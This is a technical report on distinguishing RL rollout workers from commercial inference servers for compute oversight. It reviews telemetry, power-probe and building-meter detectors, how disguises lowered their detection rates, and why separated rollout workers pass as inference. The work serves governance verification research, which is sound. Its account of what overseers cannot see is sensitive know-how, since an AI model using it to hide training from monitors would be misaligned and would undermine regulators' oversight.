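# Telling reinforcement learning rollout generation apart from ordinary inference serving

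## Rollout workers, commercial servers and who can observe them

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own attempts at a task. The model being trained, called the policy, tries each task several times, a program scores the attempts, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. A rollout is one complete attempt, including any tool calls. Producing rollouts means generating text, which the servers behind a commercial chatbot also do. Many training runs now do this on separate machines, called rollout workers, that compute no changes to the model. An overseer checking whether a data centre is training a model could therefore inspect most of the machines in a training run and find only servers answering requests. The overseer might need to know this because a rule treats training more strictly than ordinary use.

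### What a server does and what training adds

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a procedure that uses them to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Inference serving means running a finished model to answer requests from users or programs. It has two phases, prefill and decode. During prefill, the chip processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel in one pass. During decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, with a new pass through the weights for each token.

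Prefill and decode load a chip quite differently. *What is your GPU waiting for?*, a short guide from the Belgian research institute imec, highlights the number of operations performed per byte fetched from memory. Prefill performs many operations per byte, so the arithmetic units limit its speed. Decode performs very few, so the chip mostly waits for memory. Servers usually reduce this waiting by batching, which means generating the next token for many requests in the same pass so that the weights are read once for all of them.

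Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, puts this in a formula. In the simplest case, a single chip and short texts, the time to produce one token for each of b simultaneous requests is

max( pN / B , 2Nb / C )

where N is the number of parameters, p the bytes each one occupies, B the bytes per second the memory delivers and C the operations per second the chip performs. Take round numbers: 32 billion parameters at two bytes each, 4 trillion bytes per second, 1,000 trillion operations per second. Reading the weights takes 16 milliseconds, however many requests share the pass. The arithmetic for one request takes 0.064 milliseconds. A lone request would leave the arithmetic units idle more than 99% of the time, and 250 requests could share the pass before arithmetic became the bottleneck. With long texts the memory may fill up first, because each request also needs its own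 KV cache, a store of intermediate results for every token so far. A worked example in How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of an online textbook, comes to 8 GiB for a single text of about 8,000 tokens.

Training starts with the same forward pass through the weights, followed by a backward pass that runs through the layers in reverse. The backward pass computes a gradient for each weight, which is how much a small change to that weight would alter the result. After one or more backward passes, the optimizer update writes the changed weights. A large run splits its data over many chips, which have to combine their gradients before the update. A 32-billion-parameter model has 128 GB of gradients (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026, *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*), and four trainers exchanging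 them in full move hundreds of gigabytes per round. Chips that train together therefore usually sit close together on very fast links.

Inference has no backward pass, optimizer update or gradient exchange, but it can still produce heavy traffic between neighbouring chips. When a model runs across several chips, they exchange partial results inside every layer (Erdil counts four exchanges per layer in a standard design). A busy link between two chips in the same rack therefore does not by itself indicate training.

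### Once round the loop

In reinforcement learning, rollout workers receive prompts and use the policy to generate a group of answers to each, commonly 8 or 16. A verifier then scores each answer. It may be as simple as a script that compares the final answer with the known one or runs software tests. The trainer, the machine or cluster that turns scored rollouts into updated weights, computes how much better or worse each answer did than its group. The most common open method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), subtracts the group's average score and divides by the standard deviation. If 4 of 16 answers are correct and a correct answer scores 1, each correct one gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update makes correct answers more likely and wrong ones less likely. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from that group.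 The new weights then go back to the workers, a step called weight synchronisation, and the next round starts.

Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, documented such a loop running over the open internet. Their company, Prime Intellect, took an existing 32-billion-parameter model, QwQ-32B, and trained it further on mathematics and programming tasks. Each round used 16 answers to each of 256 prompts, 4,096 rollouts in all, from which the trainer made eight optimizer updates. Four kinds of machine took part:

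- Rollout workers, which belonged to outside contributors and could be as modest as consumer graphics cards, generated the answers with vLLM, an open-source engine that is also common in commercial serving. They ran the test programs for coding tasks themselves and uploaded the results as files.
- Validators checked that a worker had really used the current policy. (They are distinct from the verifier, which scores the answer.) A validator can read a finished answer in one prefill pass, which is far quicker than generating it.
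- The trainer, a trusted central cluster, did all the gradient work.
- Relay servers passed each new version of the weights from the trainer to the workers, in a broadcast that averaged 14 minutes.

Several newer systems keep this division of labour. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that ran inside one cluster. Its workers were standard servers with the same request format as OpenAI's commercial interface, plus an extra address for loading new weights. *ECHO-2* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a small central trainer with workers spread over wide-area networks. *AuroraRL* (Ruan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports tests with a trainer and workers in up to four regions of the world. It also reports that Cursor, a maker of coding software, trained its trillion-parameter Composer 2 across three GPU regions because no single region could host the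 whole job.

Other frameworks alternate between generation and training on the same chips. Every chip in these frameworks eventually runs a backward pass, so recognising a rollout worker is not difficult in the same way as in designs that separate the two jobs.

### Why the workers can sit anywhere

In a synchronous design, the trainer waits for the last rollout and the workers then wait for the new weights, so any network delay leaves one side idle. In an asynchronous design, the workers continue with a slightly old copy of the policy while the trainer computes the next one. The number of versions by which a worker's copy lags is its staleness, and learning tolerates some staleness. Jaghouar and colleagues found that a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with a lag of up to four steps matched the rewards of the synchronous run. Song and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model stably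 with a limit of six steps, but training diverged with a limit of eleven.

Within that limit, adding workers can make up for their distance from the trainer. According to Song and colleagues, keeping the trainer busy requires enough time between two releases of new weights to deliver the weights and generate the rollouts that the trainer will use in the meantime. Suppose the trainer releases weights every five steps and each step takes 60 seconds, so releases are 300 seconds apart. If delivery takes 100 seconds, the workers have 200 seconds left and must generate rollouts 1.5 times as fast as they would need to with instant delivery. Keeping the trainer running without pauses would therefore take 50% more workers.

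Nothing else requires the workers to be in a particular place. They exchange no gradients and don't need to communicate with each other. In INTELLECT-3, each inference node was an independent server, and throughput grew in proportion to the number of nodes. The trainer needs the prompt, the answer, the score and the version of the policy that produced the answer, and the training calculation is the same wherever these come from.

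### How much of the work is generation

Counting operations suggests that generation should take less computation than training. Nearly all the work in a language model is matrix multiplication, in which each weight is multiplied by an input and the product is added to a running sum. That takes two operations per weight, so generating one token with a model of N parameters takes about 2N operations. Training starts with the same forward pass and adds a backward pass. How To Scale Your Model uses the chain rule to show that the backward pass needs two matrix products of the same size for each one in the forward pass. One gives the gradient of the weights, and the other gives the gradient of the layer's inputs, which the previous layer needs. The backward pass therefore adds 4N operations, so training on a token takes about 6N. For a 32-billion-parameter model, that is about 64 billion operations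 to generate a token and 192 billion to train on it. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights for each token, so N counts only the active ones. INTELLECT-3, for example, has 106 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active. These estimates leave out the computation that relates each token to all the earlier ones. In large models, that computation becomes dominant only beyond roughly 64,000 tokens, a length that the longest rollouts reach.

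If the trainer learned once from every token generated, the rollout workers would perform a quarter of the operations, but their measured share of the time is much larger. In a September survey, *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) collect earlier measurements of synchronous runs in which rollouts took about 70%, 85% and over 90% of each training step. Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ROSE*, measured over 70% on tasks with many turns of interaction, and *SortedRL* (2026) reports that rollouts took 70% of computational resources for answers of up to 16,000 tokens. Most of these figures come from papers that propose a faster way of generating rollouts, which gives their authors some reason to choose settings where rollouts dominate. In their own tests, with shorter answers typical of a production service,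 Gholipour and colleagues measured 49%, rising to 58% when the model reasoned at greater length.

When generation and training run on separate chips, one can count the chips used for each. In *RL Systems Mind the Gap*, Chen, Cheang and Patel (2026) of the research firm SemiAnalysis ran several open models on coding tasks and recorded how long the trainer was idle waiting for rollouts. The table compares their runs with INTELLECT-3.

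| Run | Chips generating | Chips training | Share generating | Trainer waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-3 (Senghaas and colleagues) | 352 | 128 | 73% | not given |
| Qwen3-235B, long answers (Chen and colleagues) | 192 | 64 | 75% | 30% |
| Qwen3-235B, resumable rollouts (Chen and colleagues) | 64 | 32 | 67% | 60% |
| GLM-5, frequent tool use (Chen and colleagues) | 128 | 128 | 50% | 74% |
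| Qwen3-235B on newer chips (Chen and colleagues) | 24 | 32–48 | 33–43% | 30–60% |

The workers' share clearly varies, and in the last run they were a minority. But the trainer was short of samples in all four of the SemiAnalysis runs. In the GLM-5 run, it could process samples five times as fast as the workers delivered usable ones, so balancing the system by adding workers alone would have required about 640 of them, or 83% of the total.

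The memory limit on decode partly explains this. A trainer processes all the tokens of a finished rollout in parallel, which keeps its arithmetic units busy, whereas a rollout worker generates the same tokens one after another at a speed limited by memory. Batching helps until only the slowest rollouts remain. Gao and colleagues found that three quarters of rollouts finished within the first 30% of the rollout phase, after which many chips sat idle. The memory limit explains less when the model uses tools over many turns, because the chip repeatedly processes tool results and a growing history during prefill. Prefill accounted for 77% and 86% of all tokens in the two models Gao and colleagues profiled.

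Much of the remainder is waste. In the Qwen3-235B run with long answers, the system started more rollouts than it needed and discarded 60% of them, mostly slow ones. In the GLM-5 run, 55% of the problems were so easy that every answer in the group was correct, so they gave no training signal. INTELLECT-2 likewise kept sampling until it had a full batch of groups with mixed results.

Jaghouar and colleagues put their ratio of inference to training compute at 4.5 in one place and about 4 in another. The figure probably reflects the capacity of the chips over the hours they ran, much of which goes unused during decoding, rather than the operations they performed. For a model with N parameters, generating a token takes about 2N operations and training on one takes about 6N. A ratio of 4 in operations would therefore require the workers to generate twelve tokens for each one the trainer used,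 which seems unlikely.

### The same computation, put to a different use

A rollout worker and a commercial server load the same kind of weights into the same engine and run the same prefill and decode. Given the same model, prompt and sampling choices, they perform the same operations. A piece of text is a rollout because a trainer later uses it to update the model, and this happens on another machine, possibly on another continent, after the worker has finished.

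Gholipour and colleagues say that rollout generation "is not ordinary serving", and from an engineer's point of view they are right. The trainer submits tasks in batches, whereas a public service must take requests as they arrive. A synchronous run must wait for the slowest answer to finish. Tasks recur from round to round, the weights keep changing, and the trainer may want the probability the policy assigned to each token. But these differences all concern the organisation around the computation, and some are optional. For example, INTELLECT-2's trainer ignored the workers' token probabilities and computed its own.

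Batch inference, in which a finished model processes a large queue of inputs with no user waiting, also shares several of these features. Before training INTELLECT-3, Senghaas and colleagues had a finished 4-billion-parameter model answer 29,300 science problems 16 times each to gauge their difficulty. This produced about 469,000 scored answers in groups of 16, but the model that wrote them received no weight updates.

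The two workloads can even share a chip, which then counts as both training and serving hardware. Gao and colleagues noticed that serving GPUs are mostly idle. In a replayed day of production traffic, their compute units were busy 18.9% of the time on average. The system they built uses the gaps to run rollouts for one model while the same GPUs serve another model to customers, and it did so without missing the response-time targets.

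### Three observers

If the arithmetic looks the same for rollouts and ordinary serving, an overseer has to find other evidence in the incoming weights, the outgoing text, the pattern of requests, the machine's electrical behaviour or the related business records, but nobody sees all of these by default.

| Observer | Sees by default | Does not see by default |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | The customer's account and payments; which machines run, where and for how long; how much data they send and receive | Prompts, answers and weights inside the customer's machines |
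| Someone watching network traffic | Addresses, times, direction and size of transfers | The contents, if the operator encrypts them |
| Someone reading chip telemetry or a power probe | Utilisation, memory use and temperature (telemetry only); power draw over time | The text, who asked for it and where it goes next |

Telemetry is the data that a chip or server reports about itself. Operators collect it anyway to monitor their hardware. Senghaas and colleagues, for example, gathered it from all their GPUs to catch overheating and failing hardware before it could disrupt the run. An outsider can get telemetry only through software that the operator controls. A probe on the power supply measures from outside, but it provides much less information.

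How useful any of this evidence is depends on the operator. If the operator hides nothing, an overseer may need only to ask for the records. INTELLECT-2 kept a ledger of the run and of each worker's contributions, sorted by type of task, including distributed reinforcement learning. In INTELLECT-3, the address for loading a new policy is named "update_weights", so anyone with access to a worker's request log could tell what the machine was for.

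An operator who wants to hide training can lie about what the machines are doing and change any habits that would contradict the lie. Names, logs and voluntary telemetry then lose most of their value, and the useful signals are those that the operator cannot alter, or can alter only by making the training slower or more expensive. The systems in this section all come from teams that published their designs. Their traffic and timing show how recognisable rollout generation is when nobody has tried to disguise it, which is the easiest case for an overseer.

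## What chip counters and power meters can detect

An operator can rename a server or delete its logs, but the chips still draw power whenever they compute. Four studies from 2026 tested whether power and similar readings are enough to recognise training. The detector in each study, usually a workload classifier (a program that labels what a machine is doing), caught undisguised training almost every time. None of the studies tested a rollout worker, so their error rates don't carry over to reinforcement learning. How each detector would classify a rollout worker has to be inferred from the signals it responds to.

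### Nine counters on the chip

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses nine counters that NVIDIA chips already provide. These measure how busy the processor and the memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the traffic in each direction between the chip and the rest of its server. Software can read them once a second without slowing the workload, and they give no access to the model's weights or data. The researchers recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop card to data-centre chips. Of these, 867 were training (421 of them disguised), 352 were inference, and 185 were other computing, such as physics simulations, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining.

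The classifier reduces each 30 seconds of readings to 166 numbers, such as the average of each counter, how much it varies, and whether the power draw repeats at regular intervals. A random forest then assigns the label by taking a vote among 400 decision trees. The version intended for deployment votes twice, first on whether the work is machine learning and, if so, on whether it is training or inference. The second vote relies on how the readings change over time and leaves out absolute levels of power and memory, which differ from chip to chip.

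Across the whole collection, the classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It detected 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of everything else, which in a large fleet would still mean flagging many machines that were not training. On undisguised work, it was more than 99% accurate on a GPU model it had not been trained on. Against the hardest disguises, whose designers had access to an earlier version of the classifier, the detection rate fell to 43–87%.

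Rahman and Tajdari argue that physics helps an overseer detect training. Training on a given number of tokens takes roughly three times as much energy as running inference on them, because training includes a backward pass. An operator can spread that energy use over time but can't avoid it without giving up the weight updates. This is a good argument for machines that run backward passes, but a rollout worker runs none, so it has no extra energy use to detect.

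A simpler test would measure arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a chip performs per byte it fetches from memory. This can separate training, which has a high intensity, from decode, which has a low one, but it can't separate training from every other workload. Rahman and Tajdari tested 286 configurations without any training on an H100, and 101 of them (35%) fell within training's range. Prefill matched training almost exactly, and image classifiers entered the range when they processed large batches. Decode stayed outside it.

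Arithmetic intensity therefore separates prefill from decode better than it separates training from inference. A rollout worker that writes long answers to short prompts would fall on the decode side. One that processes many rounds of tool results, where prefill can account for most of the tokens, might fall within training's range, but so might a commercial server that summarises long documents.

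The inference runs in the collection included language models from the small TinyLlama to DeepSeek-R1, as well as image and speech models. They did not include rollout generation, and Rahman and Tajdari note that serving many users at once is also missing. The classifier has therefore not been tested on either of the workloads that an overseer of reinforcement learning would need to tell apart.

### Readings the operator cannot forge

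All of this assumes that the counter readings have not been falsified, which depends on who is trying to hide the training. A cloud customer controls the programs it runs but not the system underneath, so the cloud provider can take its own readings and trust them. A company that owns its data centre controls the software that reads the counters, so it can report false values to an outside regulator. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, point out that improving the classifier cannot help in that case.

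Rahman and Tajdari list three protections their results would need against such an owner. The monitoring program must read the counters through a path the owner cannot tamper with, such as a protected area of the chip's firmware. The chip must sign each reading with a key built into the hardware, in a way that prevents the owner from resending old readings. The monitoring program must also be able to prove that nobody has replaced it with a more lenient version.

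Chip makers would have to provide features of this kind, which are still a research problem. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws on a workshop of hardware-security, machine-learning and policy researchers. It lists protection against physical tampering as an open challenge, since the attackers might include states.

Tamper-proof telemetry would make it much harder to hide a trainer. It would help less with identifying rollout workers, because an accurate record of their activity would still show inference.

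### A probe on the power cable

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a Rogowski coil around the cables supplying one NVIDIA H200, so they did not rely on the chip's own reporting. The coil is a flexible loop that senses the magnetic field of a changing current. An auditor could own such a probe, so the operator would not control its readings, but the auditor would need physical access to the hardware and probably a continuous presence on site.

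The probe records one signal instead of nine, but takes 10 million readings a second instead of one. Gargiulo and Kulp made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 open language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters and 25 non-AI workloads. They recorded each model during inference and three kinds of training: ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights, training of a LoRA adapter (a small set of added weights trained in place of the full model), and training with several backward passes before each update.

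From each recording they computed 30 features, most of which describe how the signal's strength is spread across frequencies. Their random forest separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were absent from its training data. Most of the useful information lay below about 20 kHz, and cutting the number of readings by a factor of 256 made little difference, so a much cheaper recorder might be enough.

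The clearest sign of training was the optimizer update. The forward and backward passes keep the arithmetic units busy, whereas the update mostly moves numbers in and out of memory. The chip draws less current during the update, which leaves a brief, deep dip in current with a characteristic frequency content. Gargiulo and Kulp tested four disguises that were new to the detector. It detected at least 99% of the training under three of them and 48–88% under the fourth. Adding a rule that searches for the update's dip raised detection under the fourth to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28–69%.

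Every training recording in the collection contained at least one complete optimizer update. That is easy to arrange in a laboratory, but a trainer waiting for rollouts may go much longer than five seconds without an update, so a real monitor would have to record continuously. Longer recording would not help with a rollout worker, because it does not run optimizer updates.

### A meter for the whole building

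Clamping a probe to every chip in a large data centre would be laborious. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines what a single meter on a building's electricity supply could detect. The study used simulated power traces, with no measurements from a real facility.

In ordinary large-scale training, thousands of chips compute in sync and then exchange gradients. Their power drops by around 30% during each exchange, so the building's power draw pulses at about 1 Hz. Decode also runs in steps, but a server keeps adding and removing requests, so Kimpson and colleagues modelled its power as fluctuating over a broad range of frequencies with no steady pulse.

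The difficulty is that the pulse drifts, because an overheating chip or a congested link slows every step. To follow it, the researchers borrowed a tracking method from passive sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy. It works as follows:

1. Cut a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds.
2. For each frame, measure the strength of the signal in 23 narrow frequency bins between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz.
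3. Compare each bin with the median bin of its frame. L is the natural logarithm of that ratio, so a bin ten times as strong as the median gets 2.3.
4. Find the path through the frames, one bin per frame, that collects the highest total of L, with a penalty of 1 for every bin it moves up or down between frames.

The detector's score is the path's total divided by the number of frames:

V = (1/n) · max [ Σ L(k_j, j) − Σ |k_j − k_(j−1)| ]

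where n is the number of frames and k_j is the bin that the path occupies in frame j. A pulse that drifts slowly keeps a high score because the path can bend to follow it. Random fluctuations score lower because no single smooth path stays on top of them. In one example, inference scored 0.73 against an alarm threshold of about 0.91.

At a 1% false-alarm rate, the tracker detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, even when the pulse drifted widely. A simpler test for a peak at one fixed frequency detected 98% when the pulse was steady but only 23% when it drifted moderately. The most effective disguise went undetected in 13% of simulated day-long runs, and in a small experiment it required 93% more computing to train a model equally well.

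A simple meter is enough, but it must take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Averaging over a full second cancels a one-second cycle almost completely, and detection fell to 32%. A meter that reports one average a minute would be useless for this purpose.

A pulse is only indirect evidence of training. To see how far it could mislead, Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that do not train a model:

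- a program that carries out complete training steps but discards every update
- a program that computes gradients and never applies them
- a non-AI program whose load rises and falls like that of training
- the power-management loop of the hardware itself, which can oscillate at about 0.4 Hz
- an inference server whose requests arrive in regular bursts, about one a second

Kimpson and colleagues gave the verifier three decision rules, which combined several measurements of the trace. Every rule labelled all five loads as training in at least 97% of traces, although it raised false alarms on only 1% of ordinary inference. The researchers add that batch inference and servers dedicated to prefill may also have a training-like cycle.

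The three rules detected asynchronous training in 47%, 59% and 100% of traces. Here, "asynchronous" means that the timing of the training steps drifts, though the run still alternates between computing and communicating. These traces do not represent reinforcement learning with separate rollout workers, and the study explicitly excludes training without synchronised steps.

Rollout workers exchange no gradients, so a building full of them should not pulse once a second. Prompts arriving in regular bursts might trigger the detector, but the same arrival pattern would also trigger it at a commercial server. The reinforcement learning update cycle is far too slow for this tracker. A loop that releases new weights every five minutes has a frequency of about 0.003 Hz, about 90 times below the lowest frequency in the search.

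These results also depend heavily on the simulation. Its training part is based on published measurements of data-centre power, but Kimpson and colleagues built the inference part themselves and have not checked it against real traces. The 1% false-alarm rate has therefore been shown only in simulation, and confirming it would require measurements from a working facility.

### Checking a chip against its declared work

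The three detectors described so far start from examples of training or a model of it. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a detector that starts from the declared workload, which is what the operator has told the overseer the machine is running. The detector learns what the declared work looks like and raises an alarm at anything else, so it needs no examples of training, disguised or not.

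Kimpson clamped a current probe to an H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of work by a small language model with 168 million parameters. The declared work was decode, prefill and idling. An isolation forest scored how unusual each five-second window was, based on how easily random cuts through the data separated it from the others. Kimpson used separate recordings of declared decode and idling to set the threshold, choosing the level that 5% of those windows exceeded. The monitor raised an alarm only when three of five consecutive windows exceeded the threshold, so a single odd window could not trigger it.

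On the test day, the monitor caught all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson had hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for more than 8.3 of those hours, which makes the result less impressive. The monitor raised no alarms during the 28 minutes of decode, but that test was too short to rule out a rate of about six false alarms an hour.

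The monitor's accuracy depends on its reference recordings. When Kimpson left prefill out of them, the monitor flagged every window of prefill. That mistake is easy to notice, but if the operator contaminates the recordings, the monitor can miss hidden training without raising any alarm on declared work. Kimpson therefore recommends having the recordings witnessed and regularly testing the monitor with known training. The reference also becomes less accurate over time. With a reference based on about four minutes of decode, the monitor flagged 11% of the rest of the same run and 29% of decode recorded on other days.

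In principle, this approach can detect any departure from what an operator has declared. It can't flag a rollout worker whose operator has declared decoding, prefill and waiting, because the worker does nothing else.

A narrower declaration, such as one naming the model and the typical load, might help, but nobody knows how narrow it would have to be. Kimpson's reference covered one model on one chip. A commercial service with many models and changing demand would need a far broader reference, which rollouts would match more easily. Even with the narrow reference, the score ranges overlapped. Declared work scored between 0.39 and 0.68, while hidden training, honest training and non-AI work scored between 0.66 and 0.71. Rollout generation presumably differs less from serving than training does. An alarm would show only that the work was undeclared, and the overseer would have to investigate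 to find out what it was.

Kimpson also ran Gargiulo and Kulp's two published classifiers on these new recordings. The one trained with disguised examples flagged 100% of declared prefill as training. The one trained without them flagged only 2.4% of it but completely missed one of the hidden training runs. A training detector might therefore flag a rollout worker that does a lot of prefill. This would correctly link the work to training, but only by accident, because the same detector would also flag an ordinary server processing long prompts.

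### Why a rollout worker passes as inference

Training detectors look for the backward pass, the optimizer update and the synchronised exchange of gradients. In a system with separate rollout workers, all of these happen on the trainer, so these detectors should label a dedicated rollout worker as inference. The label is correct for that chip, but it becomes misleading if the overseer applies it to the whole run.

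In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) measured the energy used to develop Olmo 3, a family of open language models. They call rollout generation "functionally identical to large-scale inference deployment". It used a lot of energy because the rollouts were long, averaging more than 10,000 tokens, while the energy used per token was comparable to that of a commercial service.

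Better sensors would not solve this problem. Kimpson, Baker and Graham observe that if two workloads produce power traces with the same distribution, any detector that relies on the trace must flag them equally often. They are discussing a program that imitates training, but the same reasoning applies to a rollout worker and a commercial server that run the same model on similar requests. A detector can tell the two apart only if differences in how the computation is organised change the trace.

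An overseer who adds up training compute could miss most of it by leaving out rollout generation. In the final reinforcement learning run of Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, the rollout workers used 68,500 GPU-hours and the trainer used 27,400. With a perfect training detector that flagged the trainer but not the rollout workers, the overseer would have counted 29% of the GPU-hours and about 12% of the energy.

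An overseer could still detect the trainer if it was in a monitored building. In simulations by Kimpson, Baker and Graham, every decision rule detected a training run even when unrelated work made up half the metered load. This suggests that a meter could detect a trainer at the same site as its workers, but the simulated run trained continuously, whereas Olmo 3's trainer was idle about 75% of the time. An overseer who monitors only the workers' site cannot detect a trainer in another building or country.

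When the same chips generate rollouts and train, the detectors of Rahman and Tajdari or of Gargiulo and Kulp should in principle flag the training part of each round. But generation often takes most of the round, so a detector that classifies a few seconds at a time would label most of its samples as inference. The overseer should therefore judge the machine by its whole history and treat even occasional detections of training as significant.

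### Power patterns in reinforcement learning runs

Morrison and colleagues found that inference machines drew more power on average than training machines during Olmo 3's reinforcement learning. Rahman and Tajdari, however, cite measurements from Microsoft's cloud that suggest training machines draw more.

| Stage of development | Average power per GPU |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | 620–649 W |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 560–660 W |
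| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 272–361 W |
| Reinforcement learning: rollout workers | about 600 W (estimate) |
| Reinforcement learning: trainer | 130–220 W |

The trainer's average power was low because it spent so much time waiting for rollouts. An overseer who ranked machines by average power would place the rollout workers next to pretraining and the trainer near the bottom. High power still wouldn't identify rollout generation, since a busy commercial server could presumably draw as much. The workers' figure is also weaker evidence than the others. Dividing the reported energy by GPU-hours and building overhead gives 600 W for the workers in all four reinforcement learning runs, so Morrison and colleagues appear to have applied one estimate throughout. That figure doesn't show how the power varied over time.

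Three NVIDIA researchers, Sharma, Vegesna and Zhang (2026), came closer to a measured trace in *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*. They sampled every GPU five times a second during runs on H100 and GB200 chips to find where they could lower clock speeds without slowing the run. By default, the chips ran near their top speed in every phase, even while waiting. The results are mainly averages and energy savings, but they indicate where gaps and changes of load occur, which depends on how the system shares out its chips.

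When the same chips generate and train, their power draw follows the cycle of the training loop. The cycle's length varies from round to round with the length of the longest answer. In one test, including the longest answer's length roughly halved the error in predicting how long a round would take. An overseer would have to look for a slow, irregular cycle, perhaps minutes long, and would need hours of recordings to be confident of it.

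Other workloads also have slow power cycles. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) reports the power draw of 16 servers training an image generator. Their combined power swung between about 12 and 48 kW, particularly when training paused and the model generated images for evaluation. A detector designed to flag alternating generation and training might well misclassify this as reinforcement learning, though it would correctly detect that the machines were training a model.

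When generation and training use separate chips but take turns, each group waits while the other works. Sharma and colleagues found that these gaps were substantial. In a run with 8 chips generating and 32 training, slowing chips from their normal maximum speed only while they waited cut energy use per token by 11–13%. A rollout worker in such a system should alternate between long busy periods and regular stretches near idle. The drop toward idle is probably gradual, because the longest answers keep a few chips working.

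Regular idle stretches are somewhat unusual for a busy server. According to *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026), a collection of GPU power recordings, power during steady serving swings between prefill and decode levels without returning to idle, while power during fine-tuning drops close to idle each time the program saves a copy of the model. A rollout worker that keeps falling idle would therefore resemble fine-tuning in this respect. But few services are steadily busy. The serving GPUs in the ROSE study were mostly idle, and customer demand rises and falls. Batch inference also slows down as its last answers finish, but a single large job does so once, at the end, whereas a synchronous training run does so every round. Repeated slowdowns would be the useful sign, though an operator who submits batch jobs at regular intervals would produce them too.

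Asynchronous systems, which suit distant workers best, remove most of the waiting. In all four asynchronous runs where Sharma and colleagues adjusted the speeds automatically, they could slow the trainer with little penalty, but slowing generation never gave an acceptable result. The generation workers evidently had little time to spare, so their power traces would contain few long gaps.

The remaining signal is a worker's switch to a new version of the policy. In one of the two methods that Sharma and colleagues tested, the worker finishes its current answers before it loads the new weights, so its activity should tail off first. In the other, it stops in the middle of its answers, loads the weights, recomputes the KV caches for the unfinished text and continues. That should produce a short drop in power followed by a burst of prefill, repeated throughout the run. A commercial server also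 pauses when its operator restarts it or installs a new model, but usually not every few minutes.

No published study appears to have measured how reliably a power meter can detect these pauses. Loading weights mostly moves data through memory, as the optimizer update does, so the dip might falsely trigger a detector that searches for updates. To measure reliability, researchers would have to record a rollout worker and a commercial server running the same model on the same kind of chip, under realistic customer traffic.

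## New weights arriving at rollout workers

A rollout worker switches to a new version of the policy when the trainer sends one. A power meter can register at most the pause during the switch, but someone watching the network may be able to see the weights arrive. Network monitoring is most useful when the trainer is in another building or country. Meters at the workers' site can't measure the trainer then, but the weights have to enter the site from outside.

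In INTELLECT-2, each worker downloaded a complete 62 GB model for every training step. To save bandwidth, several systems published in 2026 send between fifty and a few hundred times less data than a full copy, which also makes the transfers easier to overlook.

### Why workers need new weights so often

Reinforcement learning of this kind is on-policy, which means that the model learns from its own attempts. A rollout from an older version shows how well that version's answers scored, which becomes less informative as the policy changes. The update rule in GRPO reflects this. For each token, the trainer computes the ratio

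r = π(token) / π_old(token)

where, in the standard form, π_old is the probability that the version that wrote the rollout gave the token, and π is the probability that the version now in training gives it. With a limit of 0.2, the value INTELLECT-2 used, a token from a successful answer stops influencing the update once r exceeds 1.2. If the old probability was 0.50 and the new one is 0.65, r is 1.3 and the token contributes nothing. The further the policy has moved, the more of each rollout goes to waste.

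Studies disagree about how much staleness is harmless. Jaghouar and colleagues saw no loss of reward with a lag of four steps, but Ruan and colleagues found that longer lags led to worse results. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 800 steps with different lags, then tested it on AIME 2024, a competition mathematics test. Given 16 attempts at each problem, the model solved 73% of the problems after training with a one-step lag, 67% with two steps and 63% with four. On an easier mathematics test, the differences were under two percentage points. AIME has only 30 problems, so chance may explain part of the gap. The result also favors the system Ruan and colleagues had built, which was designed around a short lag.

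The staleness limit a team chooses determines how often workers must receive new weights. With 60-second steps and a limit of six steps, a worker needs new weights about every six minutes. Ruan and colleagues' AuroraRL rejects work from any machine that falls two versions behind. INTELLECT-2's relay servers kept only the last five versions because the trainer usually rejected rollouts from older ones. A worker that stops receiving weights is therefore soon of no use to the run.

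### How the weights travel

How new weights reach a rollout worker depends on how far the worker is from the trainer. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) notes that when the same chips take turns generating and training, the transfer is usually a handover between programs on the same machine.

Separate chips in one cluster can exchange weights directly. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning runs, reports moving 27 GB in 0.019 seconds over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast link between chips. That was under 0.2% of the time a training step took. Over a slower connection of 30 GB per second, the transfer would take about a second. *WeightBridge* (2026) describes a software library that sends weights straight from the trainer's chips to the workers' chips. In its simplest mode, both sides stop computing until the new version is in place. It can also send weights while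 both sides keep working, but the rollouts may then be staler.

Direct transfers inside a cluster stay on its internal network, so a network tap (a device that records or fingerprints the data passing through a cable) on the site's outside connection would not capture them.

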